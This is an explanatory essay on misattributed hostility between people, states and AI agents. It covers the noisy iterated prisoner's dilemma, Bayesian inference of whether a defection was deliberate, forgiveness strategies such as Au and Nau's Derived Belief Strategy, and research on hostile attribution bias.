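# Misattributed hostility between AI agents and humans, and the repair of trust

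## Accidents, attacks and the game used to study them

Misattributed hostility is the judgement that another party meant harm when the harmful act was an accident, the product of a rule, or something the observer misperceived. People make this mistake about one another, and so do governments. People and AI agents can also make it about each other, now that agents write messages, make offers and buy goods on somebody's behalf. The mistake does the most damage when both parties would gain from continuing to cooperate, because retaliation for an attack that never happened can end an arrangement both wanted.

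An episode from the First World War illustrates each part of the problem. Along quiet stretches of the Western Front, British and German infantry kept unofficial truces in which each side held its fire, or aimed to miss, as long as the other did the same. A British officer later recalled having tea with one of his companies when he heard shouting, went out, and found soldiers of both armies standing on the earth banks in front of their trenches. A salvo of shells then arrived. It did no damage, but everyone took cover and the British began swearing at the Germans. One German climbed back up and shouted that his side was very sorry, hoped no one was hurt, and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery".

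The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) told the story in *The Evolution of Cooperation* to show that the truces had acquired a moral side, since the speaker seemed to regret a breach of trust as well as fear retaliation. The computer scientists Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, treated it as a problem of inference. The British had to decide whether the salvo was deliberate, and the apology convinced them because it fitted how the German infantry had behaved until then.

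The act, the intention, the signal and the belief were all different in this story. The act was the shelling, but the infantry opposite, a Saxon unit, intended to keep the truce. The signal that reached the British was shells from the German side, with nothing to show who had ordered them. Judging by their swearing, the British believed that the men opposite had broken the peace.

The gunners may well have fired on purpose. Axelrod notes that artillery was much less exposed to retaliation than infantry and so had less of a stake in the truces, which is why infantrymen on both sides tried to stay on good terms with the artillery's forward observers. If the gunners did fire on purpose, the British correctly saw the shelling as deliberate but blamed the wrong people. The same mistake can occur whenever people treat several decision-makers as one, such as a company and its billing software, or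 a customer and the program that bargains for him.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Researchers use a game called the prisoner's dilemma to study such situations precisely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, it began with an experiment in early 1950, in which Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. The name comes from a story that Albert Tucker added for an audience of psychologists, about two prisoners who must each choose between informing on the other and staying silent.

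Each of two players chooses, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate (help the other at a cost to oneself) or to defect (decline to). The usual payoffs are these, with your own points first:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting scores higher either way for both players, so two players who each maximize their own score get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

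Other numbers work if they keep this order. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, writes the condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect (5), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S the "sucker's payoff" of a lone cooperator (0). Theorists usually add that R must exceed the average of T and S. Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5, so two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating.

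Axelrod argued that trench warfare fitted this pattern. Each battalion could shoot to kill or shoot to miss. Weakening the enemy helped a battalion whatever the enemy did, because a major battle might come, but both battalions preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing.

The philosophers Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, dispute that the game explains the truces. They cite the historian Tony Ashworth's estimate that a truce held only about a quarter of the time, and point out that the game doesn't explain why there was no truce the rest of the time. Breaches were common, although two players who both reciprocate should never have any. Retaliation tended to be three for one. They also find Axelrod's case for the payoffs brief and informal.

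These are strong objections to using the game to explain the history. They matter less when the game is used in experiments, where the experimenter sets the payoffs and can add accidents at a known rate. Ashworth found that some breaches were caused by gunners whose incentives differed from those of the infantry, and by hotheads whom a unit could not always control. A model with accidents would include causes of this kind. To soldiers in the opposite trench, a hothead's shot would look much like a decision by the battalion.

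### Why repetition can sustain cooperation

A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate if the game is played only once. The same is true if both players know how many rounds there will be. Both defect in the last round because no later round depends on it. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The reasoning fails when neither player knows which round will be the last, because a player who defects in one round may then face retaliation in the next. Axelrod also used the trenches to illustrate this, since the same small units faced each other for long periods and could retaliate if the other side broke its restraint.

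To find how likely another round must be, we can compare three plans for playing with a partner who uses tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Let w be the probability that another round follows the current one.

- If you always cooperate, you can expect 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − w).
- If you always defect, you get 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w).
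- If you alternate, starting with a defection, you get 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − w²).

Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation does at least as well as steady defection when w is 1/2 or more, and at least as well as alternation when w is 2/3 or more. Axelrod gives the general theorem that no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat itself if w is at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the larger of these is 2/3, which corresponds to a game that lasts three rounds on average. Cooperation therefore does not need a very long future, but it does need players to respond to defections, which requires them to recognize one.

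### Noise

The calculation above holds only if players do what they mean to do and see what the other player did. Noise is anything that makes the observed act differ from the intended one, and ε is its rate. In the 2005 tournament that Au and Nau entered, ε was 0.1, so on average one intended move in ten turned into its opposite.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) defines noise as random errors in implementing a choice. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, 2002) uses a broader definition, which covers any difference between the outcome someone meant a partner to have and the one the partner got. It also separates negative noise, which makes an outcome worse than the actor intended, from positive noise, which makes it better. Misattributed hostility comes from negative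 noise. A single mistaken defection can make two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating, and if they slide from there into permanent mutual defection, each loses 2 points in every remaining round.

Noise can enter at two places. In an execution error, the actor does something other than what it intended, and both sides see the same act. In *Don't Look Back in Anger*, the political scientists Herrera and Kydd (2023) give the example of the American bombing of the Chinese embassy during the Kosovo war in 1999, which killed three people and injured 20. The United States said it had worked from an outdated map and believed it was attacking a building linked to the Serbian regime. Nobody doubted that American bombs had hit the embassy, but China had to judge whether the United States had meant to hit it.

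In a perception error, an act is carried out as intended, but the observer sees or records it wrongly. Herrera and Kydd describe a government that is fighting rebels and suspects a neighbouring state of arming them. It cannot observe the aid, so it infers it from the number of attacks. If the rebels get their weapons elsewhere, the government records defection in months when the neighbour records its own cooperation. When the government retaliates, it believes it is responding to an attack, but the neighbour considers the retaliation unprovoked. Each can go on thinking itself innocent because their records differ. Herrera and Kydd add that researchers have studied both types of error without always noticing that a remedy for one may not work for the other.

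Real cases do not always fit one type of error. In Au and Nau's tournament, the wrong move entered the record and determined the payoffs, as in an execution error, but the player who had made it was not told that anything had gone wrong and so had no reason to apologise.

Parties may also agree on every physical fact but disagree about what the act counts as. Herrera and Kydd imagine an arms agreement that limits warheads to 1,000. An increase from 990 to 1,000 draws no complaint, while one from 1,000 to 1,010 is a violation, though the two are almost the same militarily. If the parties never settled the limit, one may sincerely believe the act was allowed and the other that it was a violation.

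### What misattributed hostility is not

Misattributed hostility occurs when someone concludes that another party set out to cheat him, but the real cause was incompetence, an accident or an expectation the other party never agreed to meet. Suppose a supplier doesn't deliver goods on the day a buyer expects them. If the supplier misjudged his stock or had an accident on the road, he didn't intend to cheat the buyer. If he had promised nothing and the buyer had merely got used to deliveries on Tuesdays, the buyer is disappointed but nobody has wronged him. But if the supplier broke a promise by selling the goods to a higher bidder, hoping the buyer would put up with it, he defected, and the buyer who feels betrayed has read him correctly. An observer too eager to excuse that defection makes the opposite mistake.

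Philosophers draw similar distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that to trust someone is to rely on them to be both competent and willing to do something. A breach can therefore come from a lack of either, and the hostile reading mistakes a lack of competence for a lack of will. The entry also discusses the philosopher Annette Baier's remark that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but does not betray him. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers have overlooked Baier's middle term, "let down". The term is useful because a partner who made an honest mistake has often let the other side down, and may owe something for it, without having betrayed anyone.

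Trust here means the willingness to depend on another party whose conduct one cannot fully check. The limit on checking is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, past a certain point, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust them. Many philosophers require more, such as goodwill from the person trusted, and would call what this definition describes mere reliance. The thinner definition is useful because it applies to machines whether or not they can have goodwill toward anyone.

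Cooperation can begin without much trust. Axelrod, in a shorter version of his book, held that its real foundation is the durability of the relationship. But durability may not be enough after an apparent breach. One player has to risk a payoff of 0 by cooperating first with a partner whose last visible move was a defection. Trust repair is anything either player does after a real or supposed breach to restore the willingness to take that risk.

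### Noise for language-model agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a large amount of text to produce text. A language-model agent is an LLM that takes actions, such as sending messages, making offers or buying goods, with little supervision. It acts through tools, which are other programs that send the e-mail, search the database or move the money. Whether such an agent has intentions in the way a soldier does is disputed. In the game, an agent's intention means only the move it selected, as distinct from the move that took effect. Several ordinary faults can make the two moves differ or hide which move the agent selected.

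Late replies are the most familiar kind of accident mistaken for hostility. Van Lange and colleagues give the example of someone who cannot answer an e-mail because the local network is down. The sender takes the silence as a slight and decides to make that person wait next time. An AI agent may be silent because a server is overloaded or because a human supervisor has not yet approved its answer, and the other party cannot tell which from the silence.

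A failed tool can produce either type of error. If a payment service drops an agent's payment request, the money does not arrive and both sides can see that, so this is an execution error. If the money does arrive but the payee's agent reads the previous day's account balance, the payee records a default that never happened.

AI agents can also lose context, a problem with no close parallel in the trenches. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so in a long exchange the software around it may cut or condense the earlier part. If an agreement is lost this way, the agent may reopen a point it had already conceded, which looks like bad faith to the person. The agent may also lose a request it made and, when the person does exactly what it asked, treat the result as interference.

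Curt written messages lead to perception errors because they give little sign of tone. A person typing on a phone may reply with just "no", and an agent instructed to be brief may refuse an offer in three words, with no ill will in either case.

Unexplained policies can lead to misattributed hostility even when one side acts as it intended and the other observes the act accurately. A shop's agent might decline a refund because a rule forbids refunds after thirty days, but the customer sees only the refusal. An employee might decline to tell a purchasing agent what other clients pay because his firm does not allow it, but give no reason. In both cases, the observer has to guess the reason for the refusal.

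## How an observer infers intention from a noisy act

In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) had people play a repeated game in which noise sometimes changed their moves, but each player could see which move the other had intended. These players cooperated more than people who saw only the moves that took effect, and about as much as people who played without noise. Most of them responded only to the intended moves. Much of the damage that noise does to cooperation therefore seems to come from not knowing what the other side meant to do.

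Outside the laboratory, an observer has to infer intention from the act and from what he already knows about the other party and about how often things go wrong.

### The probability that a defection was an accident

Suppose your partner in the prisoner's dilemma defects. Either he meant to cooperate and noise changed his move, or he meant to defect and did. Let p be the prior, which is the probability you gave to friendly intent before you saw the move. Friendly intent here means only that he chose to cooperate in this round. A friendly partner's move comes out as a defection with probability ε, and a hostile partner's with probability 1 − ε. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the posterior:

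P(friendly | defection) = εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)]

Suppose you play 1,000 rounds, with a prior of 0.95 that your partner means to cooperate and noise of 0.10. Your partner means to cooperate in 950 rounds, and noise turns 95 of these into defections. Your partner means to defect in the other 50, and 45 of those defections go through. You see 140 defections, 95 of them accidental, so the probability that a given defection was an accident is 95/140, or about 0.68. The table repeats the calculation for two other cases.

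| Prior p | Noise ε | Accidental defections per 1,000 rounds | Deliberate defections per 1,000 rounds | P(friendly) after one defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 95 | 45 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 19 | 49 | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 80 | 180 | 0.31 |

The partner is equally friendly in the first two rows, but a defection is much stronger evidence of intent in the second. Lowering the noise from 0.10 to 0.02 removes four-fifths of the accidents and hardly changes the number of deliberate defections, so most of the remaining defections are deliberate. If a payment service loses one request in ten, a missing payment from a client who nearly always means to pay is probably the service's fault. If the service loses only one in fifty, the same client probably chose not to pay.

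An observer who overestimates a system's reliability will therefore see hostility that isn't there. Someone who believes ε is 0.02 when it is 0.10 will put the chance of an accident at 28% instead of 68%. A customer who assumes that a company's software always does what the company wants has in effect set ε to zero, and will see every fault as deliberate.

The third row shows how much the prior matters, since a partner with a weaker record gets much less benefit of the doubt for the same act on the same channel. People with a hostile attribution bias, a stable tendency to read hostile intent into ambiguous acts, judge as if p were lower than the evidence warrants.

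A prior of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1 in favour of friendly intent. A defection multiplies those odds by ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 when ε is 0.10, and leaves them at about 2 to 1. A defection is therefore more likely to be an accident than an attack only if p is greater than 1 − ε, which means that the prior probability of hostile intent must be lower than the error rate ε.

An observer can also use odds to work out how much a second observation would help. Suppose the partner's intention stays the same from one round to the next. If he defects again, the probability that he is friendly drops from 0.68 to 0.19, and if he cooperates, it returns to 0.95. An observer who can wait one round before responding will usually know far more than one who responds at once.

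### When to retaliate

A belief about intent doesn't by itself settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes may have very different costs. Let L_f be the cost of punishing an innocent party and L_m the cost of ignoring a real attack. If you retaliate, your expected loss is P(friendly) × L_f. If you don't, it is P(hostile) × L_m. Retaliating is the better choice only if

P(hostile) > L_f / (L_f + L_m)

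If punishing an innocent partner and ignoring an attack are equally harmful, the threshold is 1/2, and it is better to retaliate whenever hostility is the more likely explanation. If punishing an innocent partner is three times as harmful as ignoring an attack, the threshold is 3/4, and it is better to hold back even in the second row of the table, where the probability of hostility is 0.72. If ignoring an attack is four times as harmful as punishing an innocent partner, the threshold falls to 1/5, and it is better to retaliate even in the first row, where the defection was probably an accident.

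In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential losses often favour patience. Suppose retaliating against a friendly partner would replace ten rounds of mutual cooperation with mutual defection, a loss of 20 points. Cooperating for one more round with a partner who really has turned hostile loses 1 point, because you get 0 instead of 1. The threshold for retaliating is then 20/21, or about 0.95. But L_m should also include any later losses caused by what the other side learns from going unpunished. A country that ignores an incursion, for example, may lose little that day but a great deal later. These later losses are much harder to estimate.

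### Bayesian theory of mind

The same reasoning applies to behaviour much more complex than a choice between two moves. Theory of mind is the ability to explain what others do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models this ability as Bayesian inference. The observer assumes that people choose roughly efficient means to their goals. He then estimates how probable the observed actions would be under each possible goal and weights that probability by the prior probability of the goal.

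"Action Understanding as Inverse Planning" reports three experiments using animations of an agent moving through a simple maze towards one of several objects. People judged the agent's goal as it moved, judged it in retrospect, or predicted what it would do next, and the paper's models predicted their answers well. The models have a parameter, β, that corresponds to ε and sets how reliably the agent takes the best available step. If β is high, a detour is strong evidence that the agent is heading somewhere else, but if β is low, the detour may mean nothing. People reason in much the same way when they see a competent organisation do something harmful and conclude that it meant to.

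Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman walking down a street who stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that nobody noticed. Similarly, a sudden defection may be an accident, a change of policy, or part of a plan the observer didn't know about.

The maze models assume that the agent sees its surroundings correctly, which is false in many cases of misattributed hostility, such as the bombing from an outdated map. Unlike in a repeated game, the observer also stands outside the maze, so the agent never reacts to his conclusions.

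### How many defections to forgive

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built a Bayesian observer into a player of the noisy prisoner's dilemma. Most learning programs treat the moves that took effect as the state of the game, so they cannot represent the possibility that the other player meant to cooperate and failed. Mahadew and Shock made the intended moves the hidden state and the visible moves noisy evidence of it. Their agent knows the noise rate ε but must learn how the other player tends to respond after each outcome. It chooses moves partly for their payoff and partly for what it can learn from them.

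They also derived how many defections such an agent should forgive. Suppose it sees k defections in h rounds. Let p now be the learned probability that a cooperating partner still means to cooperate in the next round, so that pʰ is the probability that he stays friendly for all h rounds. The agent compares two explanations. If the partner meant to cooperate throughout, all k defections were accidents. If he meant to defect throughout, his h − k cooperative moves were the accidents. The first explanation is more probable as long as k is no greater than

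k* = ⌊ ½ ( h + ln[pʰ/(1 − pʰ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/ε] ) ⌋

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The first term, h/2, would be the answer if the two explanations were equally probable beforehand. The second raises or lowers it according to how probable lasting friendliness was, and it counts for less when the channel is reliable, because each move is then stronger evidence. When h is 1, the formula reduces to the rule that p must be at least 1 − ε.

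Take h = 5 rounds, p = 0.907 and ε = 0.10. Then p⁵ is 0.614, which gives odds of 1.59 and log odds of 0.46. Dividing 0.46 by the logarithm of 0.9/0.1, which is 2.20, gives 0.21. Adding h gives 5.21, and half of that is 2.6, which rounds down to 2. The agent should forgive two defections in five rounds and treat a third as evidence of hostility.

That answer is probably too generous, because the formula leaves out partners who are hostile in some rounds and friendly in others. If each of the five rounds is friendly with probability 0.907, independently of the rest, there is a 50% chance that two defections were one accident and one deliberate act, and a 27% chance that both were accidents. Mahadew and Shock check a version that allows such mixtures and report that it lowers the threshold by at most one defection. Their appendix also lists a threshold of 1 for this case, where the formula gives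 2, so the exact threshold is less reliable than the reasoning behind it.

They report that their agent did better against tit-for-tat than an otherwise similar one that couldn't represent intentions, until the noise reached 0.25 and the two converged. The advantage looks small. In shorter trial runs with the same settings and ε = 0.10, both agents averaged 2.57 points a round, and the rates of mutual cooperation were 63% and 57%. The comparison also favours the new agent, because only it was told the noise rate. Most of the advantage disappeared in a game where nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, since whether a harmful move was deliberate matters less there.

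### When both players infer intentions

When two copies of the agent played each other, however, cooperation held up fairly well at ε = 0.10 but collapsed by ε = 0.15, where they scored worse than agents that couldn't represent intentions.

| Noise ε | Learned p | p needed to forgive one defection (1 − ε) | p⁵ | Forgivable defections in 5 rounds | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.954 | 0.95 | 0.790 | 2 | 80% |
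| 0.10 | 0.907 | 0.90 | 0.614 | 2 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 0.761 | 0.85 | 0.255 | 2 | 25% |

The probability that the partner would stay friendly for five rounds fell from 0.79 to 0.26, but the agents did not become worse at telling accidents from attacks. The limit on forgivable defections was 2 at all three noise levels. Even at ε = 0.15, a partner who was friendly throughout would stay within that limit 97% of the time, and a hostile one less than 3% of the time.

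Beliefs about hostility can make themselves true. Suppose noise turns one of Ann's moves into a defection, and Bob's estimate of her goodwill falls just below the level at which he forgives. Bob then defects on purpose. Ann correctly concludes that he meant it, so she defects too, and Bob correctly concludes that she is hostile. Only Bob's first inference was wrong, and even that one may have been reasonable given the evidence. Each round of retaliation also enters both players' records and lowers their estimates of each other's goodwill, so they are less likely to excuse the next accident.

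Tit-for-tat has no beliefs about the other player that could be damaged in this way. It retaliates once and then responds to the other player's next move, so the other player can keep learning the same stable pattern. Two agents that revise their opinions of each other don't give each other a stable pattern to learn. Mahadew and Shock note that their agent's learning method assumes the opponent's policy doesn't change, which is false when the opponent is another copy of the agent.

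Two of their other results suggest ways to prevent the collapse. When they gave the agents a starting assumption that the other player reciprocates, cooperation at ε = 0.15 was 71%, compared with 26% without it. An agent that expects reciprocity can readily explain a retaliatory defection. Slower updating also helped. In trial runs at ε = 0.10, agents that updated their model of the other player every 50 rounds cooperated 74% of the time, compared with 17% for those that updated every 5 rounds. Frequent updating let short runs of bad luck change the agents' models of each other.

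When two players each infer the other's intentions, they can still end up cooperating. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that values another player's payoff in proportion to its belief, initially 0.5, that the other player is the same kind of agent. In simulated populations where successful strategies spread, simple rules such as tit-for-tat could no longer sustain cooperation once the error rate exceeded 10%, while this agent still outcompeted the others at two to three times that rate.

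A likely reason is that the agent takes account of what the other player believed. If Alice refuses to help Bob after he has refused to help her, Bob considers both that she may be selfish and that she may be a cooperator who has concluded that he is selfish. If he had helped her and she then refused, he would think she was much more likely to be selfish. The agent in effect judges whether a refusal was justified, as well as whether it was intended. It also forgives little in the first few rounds and much more once its belief is firm, whereas generous tit-for-tat forgives at a fixed rate whatever the partner's record. These results can't be compared numerically with Mahadew and Shock's because the games, the error model and the measure of success all differ.

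Perception errors were much more damaging than execution errors. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also simulated a population in which players never met twice and judged one another by watching how they treated others. Here the agent tolerated execution errors above 20%, but selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5% of actions. Each agent assumes that the others saw what it saw. When that assumption is wrong, the agent cannot explain retaliation for an act missing from its own record.

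### The Derived Belief Strategy

If hasty revision is part of the problem, a player can make it a rule to wait. Au and Nau built such a rule into the Derived Belief Strategy, the program they entered in the 2005 tournament. In five steps, the program learns what the other player regularly does and checks whether a departure from that habit lasts, without ever calculating the probability of friendly intent.

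1. **Learn the regular behaviour.** The program keeps four rules, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, which give the probability that the other player will cooperate next. At the start it assumes that the other player uses tit-for-tat. It gives each round three-quarters of the weight of the round after it, so that old behaviour fades. Once the player has responded in the same way several times running to the same situation, the program treats that response as fixed.
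2. **Flag a deviation.** If the player then does something that a fixed rule excludes, the program marks the rule as violated.
3. **Wait.** The program goes on acting as if the old rule held, and counts further violations. If the player does the expected thing the next time the situation arises, the count returns to zero.
4. **Revise.** If the count passes a threshold, which was 4 in the best version, the program concludes that the player has really changed. It learns new rules and uses the old ones as a stopgap until they fail as well.
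5. **Choose a move.** The program looks 60 rounds ahead and picks the move with the highest expected total, assuming that its current model stays true. If the model resembles tit-for-tat, that move is always to cooperate.

Suppose a tit-for-tat player has cooperated after every round of mutual cooperation and then, because of noise, defects in round 40. The program and the player both cooperate in round 41, so in round 42 the situation is the same as before the accident. The player cooperates as expected, and the suspicion lapses. Waiting also helps when noise has changed the program's own move without its knowledge. The other player's retaliation then looks like an unexplained deviation, and the program waits for it to pass.

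Waiting one round would not have been enough, because accidents at a rate of 10% often come in clusters. Au and Nau calculate that a game of 200 rounds has an 84% chance of containing errors in two consecutive rounds, a 16% chance of three in a row and a 2% chance of four. Averaging past behaviour helps little, because a cluster can shift a recent average enough to change the next move.

The best version came third of 165 programs, with an average of 408.0 points a game, while tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2. The top two programs, with 433.8 and 414.1, depended on collusion. Each entrant could submit up to 20 programs, and two teams had 19 of theirs recognize the twentieth by its opening moves and then cooperate while it defected. Neither team's 20 programs averaged as much as 380.

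The Derived Belief Strategy also tolerated defection selectively. Against the 105 programs that weren't part of a colluding team, it achieved mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, reached 55%, but it cooperated while the other player defected in 20% of rounds, compared with 15% for the Derived Belief Strategy.

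The ranking may overstate the strategy's strength. Au and Nau entered 20 programs of their own, nine of which were versions of this strategy, and most of those nine cooperated with each other, which probably raised their scores. The method also suits opponents with clear habits, which are common in such tournaments. When an opponent's normal behaviour is erratic, the method finds few fixed rules and so has little basis for detecting a deviation.

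### An opponent that hides behind the noise

Every method described so far forgives some defections because they look like accidents. An opponent that knows this can defect deliberately without being punished, but only about as often as accidents happen. Au and Nau call such a player a hypocrite. It usually behaves like tit-for-tat but occasionally defects without provocation. They concede that their program cannot tell these defections from noise.

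The first row of the table of posteriors describes such a player. With ε at 0.10, a partner who always means to cooperate appears to defect in 10% of rounds. A hypocrite who means to defect in 5% of rounds appears to do so in 14%. Even an observer who knows the hypocrite's habits exactly can assign only a 0.68 probability to each apparent defection being an accident, and cannot tell which ones were deliberate.

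The observer can learn more from the whole record than from any single act. Over 200 rounds, he would expect about 20 defections from the honest partner and 28 from the hypocrite. Chance moves the honest partner's total by about 4 in either direction, so 28 defections are suspicious but weak evidence of hypocrisy. A test that wrongly accuses one honest partner in twenty would need almost 400 rounds to catch four hypocrites in five.

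But the need to stay hidden also limits how much the hypocrite can gain. Over 200 rounds against a partner who always means to cooperate, he gains about 15 points from these defections and the partner loses about 25. Each would have expected 578 points if both had always meant to cooperate. The partner would lose the same 25 points in 13 rounds of mutual defection. When noise is moderate, a player can therefore lose less by tolerating a cautious hypocrite than by risking a feud with an honest partner. More noise makes tolerance less worthwhile, because the hypocrite can defect more without being detected.

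Another weakness of the Derived Belief Strategy is that one expected move resets its count to zero. A hypocrite who knew this could defect after mutual cooperation, cooperate long enough to clear the count, and defect again. He could defect in about a third of all rounds without reaching the threshold. An observer who also kept a running total of defections wouldn't be fooled, since 10 defections in 30 rounds is far more than 10% noise would normally produce. The observer could use the count to detect a partner who has changed and the total to detect one who defects too often. Keeping a long-run total is a simple form of anomaly detection, which *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) proposes as a defence against deception among agents that model one another's reasoning.

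Counting works only if the observer knows the true error rate. An honest partner on a channel with 14% noise would produce the same total as the hypocrite on a channel with 10% noise. Timing may help tell them apart. Genuine accidents should be no more common in rounds when defecting brings the largest gain, so a supplier whose deliveries go astray only when market prices are high deserves more suspicion than one whose errors follow no pattern.

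An observer can't reliably learn whether a hostile move was intended by asking the other player, because a player who meant harm would also claim an accident. Au and Nau (2006), in *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments*, considered letting agents report noise to each other through an agreed protocol. They believe that no protocol can be guaranteed to identify the moves affected by noise unless the agents already trust each other completely.

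## Seeing hostility that is not there: people and language models

Two observers who know the same error rate can still disagree about whether an act was deliberate, because they start with different priors. In almost every setting, someone with a hostile attribution bias expects more hostility than the evidence warrants. Much of the research on this bias concerns aggressive children.

### How psychologists measure the bias

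The usual test for children, associated with the psychologist Kenneth Dodge, consists of short stories about ambiguous provocations. Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015) used ten of them in *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context*. In one, a child is walking to school in new shoes when another child bumps into him from behind and he lands in a puddle. The child taking the test imagines this happening to him and says whether the other child did it by accident or on purpose. He then picks one of three responses, one of them aggressive. His bias score is the share of stories for which he answered "on purpose".

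How often children report hostility may depend a good deal on how the question is worded. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims* asked young children why another child had, for example, ruined their drawing, and offered a choice of explanations only if the answer was unclear. It coded 15% of the answers as hostile and 58% as benign. In a Brazilian study, *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, just over two-thirds of four-year-olds gave hostile readings. The researchers suspect this was partly because they asked a closed question about whether the character was mean. The children who gave hostile readings at four were no more aggressive than the others at six or seven.

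Combs, Penn and colleagues (2007) developed a questionnaire for adults in *The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ)*. They wrote 25 stories about unpleasant events and had 200 students rate how intentional each event seemed, from 1 to 7. They kept the five stories with the highest ratings, the five with the lowest and the five closest to the midpoint. In one story, you pass some teenagers in a shopping mall and hear them start to laugh. After reading it, you write why you think they laughed, and rate whether they did it on purpose, how angry you would be and how much you would blame them. Then you write what you would do. Two raters score the written answers for hostility and aggression from 1 to 5.

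Among 322 students who took the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire (AIHQ), the average hostility score was 1.1 for accidental events, 2.5 for ambiguous ones and 3.5 for intentional ones. Students with higher scores also tended to score higher for paranoia and hostility on other questionnaires, but not for magical beliefs or odd perceptions. The AIHQ therefore seems to measure suspicion rather than unusual thinking in general. A project that evaluated tests for people with schizophrenia declined to recommend it for further study, mainly because scores were too weakly related to outcomes such as employment and daily living. *Revisiting the validity of measures of social cognitive bias in schizophrenia* (2021) argues that these may be the wrong outcomes for a test of distrust.

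A more basic limitation is that the ambiguous stories have no right answer. There is no fact about whether the imaginary child meant to cause the fall into the puddle. A high score therefore shows that someone sees more hostility than other people do, but not that he is mistaken.

### The link with aggression

*Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019) combined 219 results from 111 studies with 29,272 participants. On average, more aggressive children scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on hostile attribution than less aggressive children, close to the 0.35 found in a 2002 review. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen child from the more aggressive group would score higher than one from the less aggressive group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

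Almost all of these results came from imaginary stories. When children dealt with a real peer, the difference was 1.33 standard deviations, which would raise the 59% to 83%. That figure is very uncertain because it rests on only three results from two studies. If it is accurate, questionnaires understate how much the bias matters when people are upset.

If children become aggressive because they misread others as hostile, the bias should be linked more closely to retaliation than to aggression in general. This prediction failed, as the differences were 0.36 for retaliatory aggression and 0.33 for aggression in general, too close to tell apart. Verhoef and colleagues point out that most aggressive children retaliate to some extent, so the two measures may largely have captured the same behaviour.

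Dodge and colleagues followed 1,299 children from 12 groups in nine countries for four years, starting at about age eight. In the third year, the children read hostile intent into 38.5% of the stories and predicted that they would respond aggressively in 9.8%. They predicted aggression 19.6% of the time when they saw the intent as hostile and 3.7% of the time when they saw it as benign.

This fivefold difference is probably too large to be a change within the same child, which is how the paper presents it. The two percentages average out to the overall 9.8%, so they seem to pool all the children's answers, and children who are both suspicious and aggressive would widen the gap. The paper's statistical model of the link within each child gave an odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise 3.7% only to about 5.3%.

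The bias also predicted later aggression, but mainly in the children's own reports. After allowing for earlier aggression, the standardized effect was 0.18 on the children's ratings of themselves and a statistically insignificant 0.04 on their mothers' ratings. Some children may simply have described themselves as aggressive both in the stories and in life. Filipino children did not fit the general pattern, since they had relatively high aggression but the second-lowest bias of the 12 groups.

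There is somewhat better evidence that the bias contributes to aggression. *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment Among Adolescents* cites a four-week diary study in which aggression rose in the weeks when hostile attributions did. It also cites several treatments that reduced both, and one that did not. But aggression also seems to increase the bias. In the study by Dodge and colleagues, children who were more aggressive in the second year showed more bias in the third, perhaps because other children had started to attack them.

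### Telling the bias from other kinds of suspicion

A child who provokes attacks and then expects them has a pessimistic but accurate prior, which produces the same answers on these tests as a bias would. Dodge and colleagues think genuine threats probably helped make some groups more vigilant than others. Combs and colleagues list racism among the experiences that earlier researchers had linked to a hostility bias, and someone who often experiences racism has reason to expect it.

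To tell an accurate prior from a bias, a researcher has to know what the other party intended, as an experimenter does in a noisy game. With 10% noise, as calculated earlier, 69% of defections are deliberate if partners mean to cooperate in 80% of rounds, but only 32% are if they mean to in 95%. After learning how each group behaves, someone with an accurate prior would estimate roughly these shares, while a biased player would keep overestimating the share for the friendlier group.

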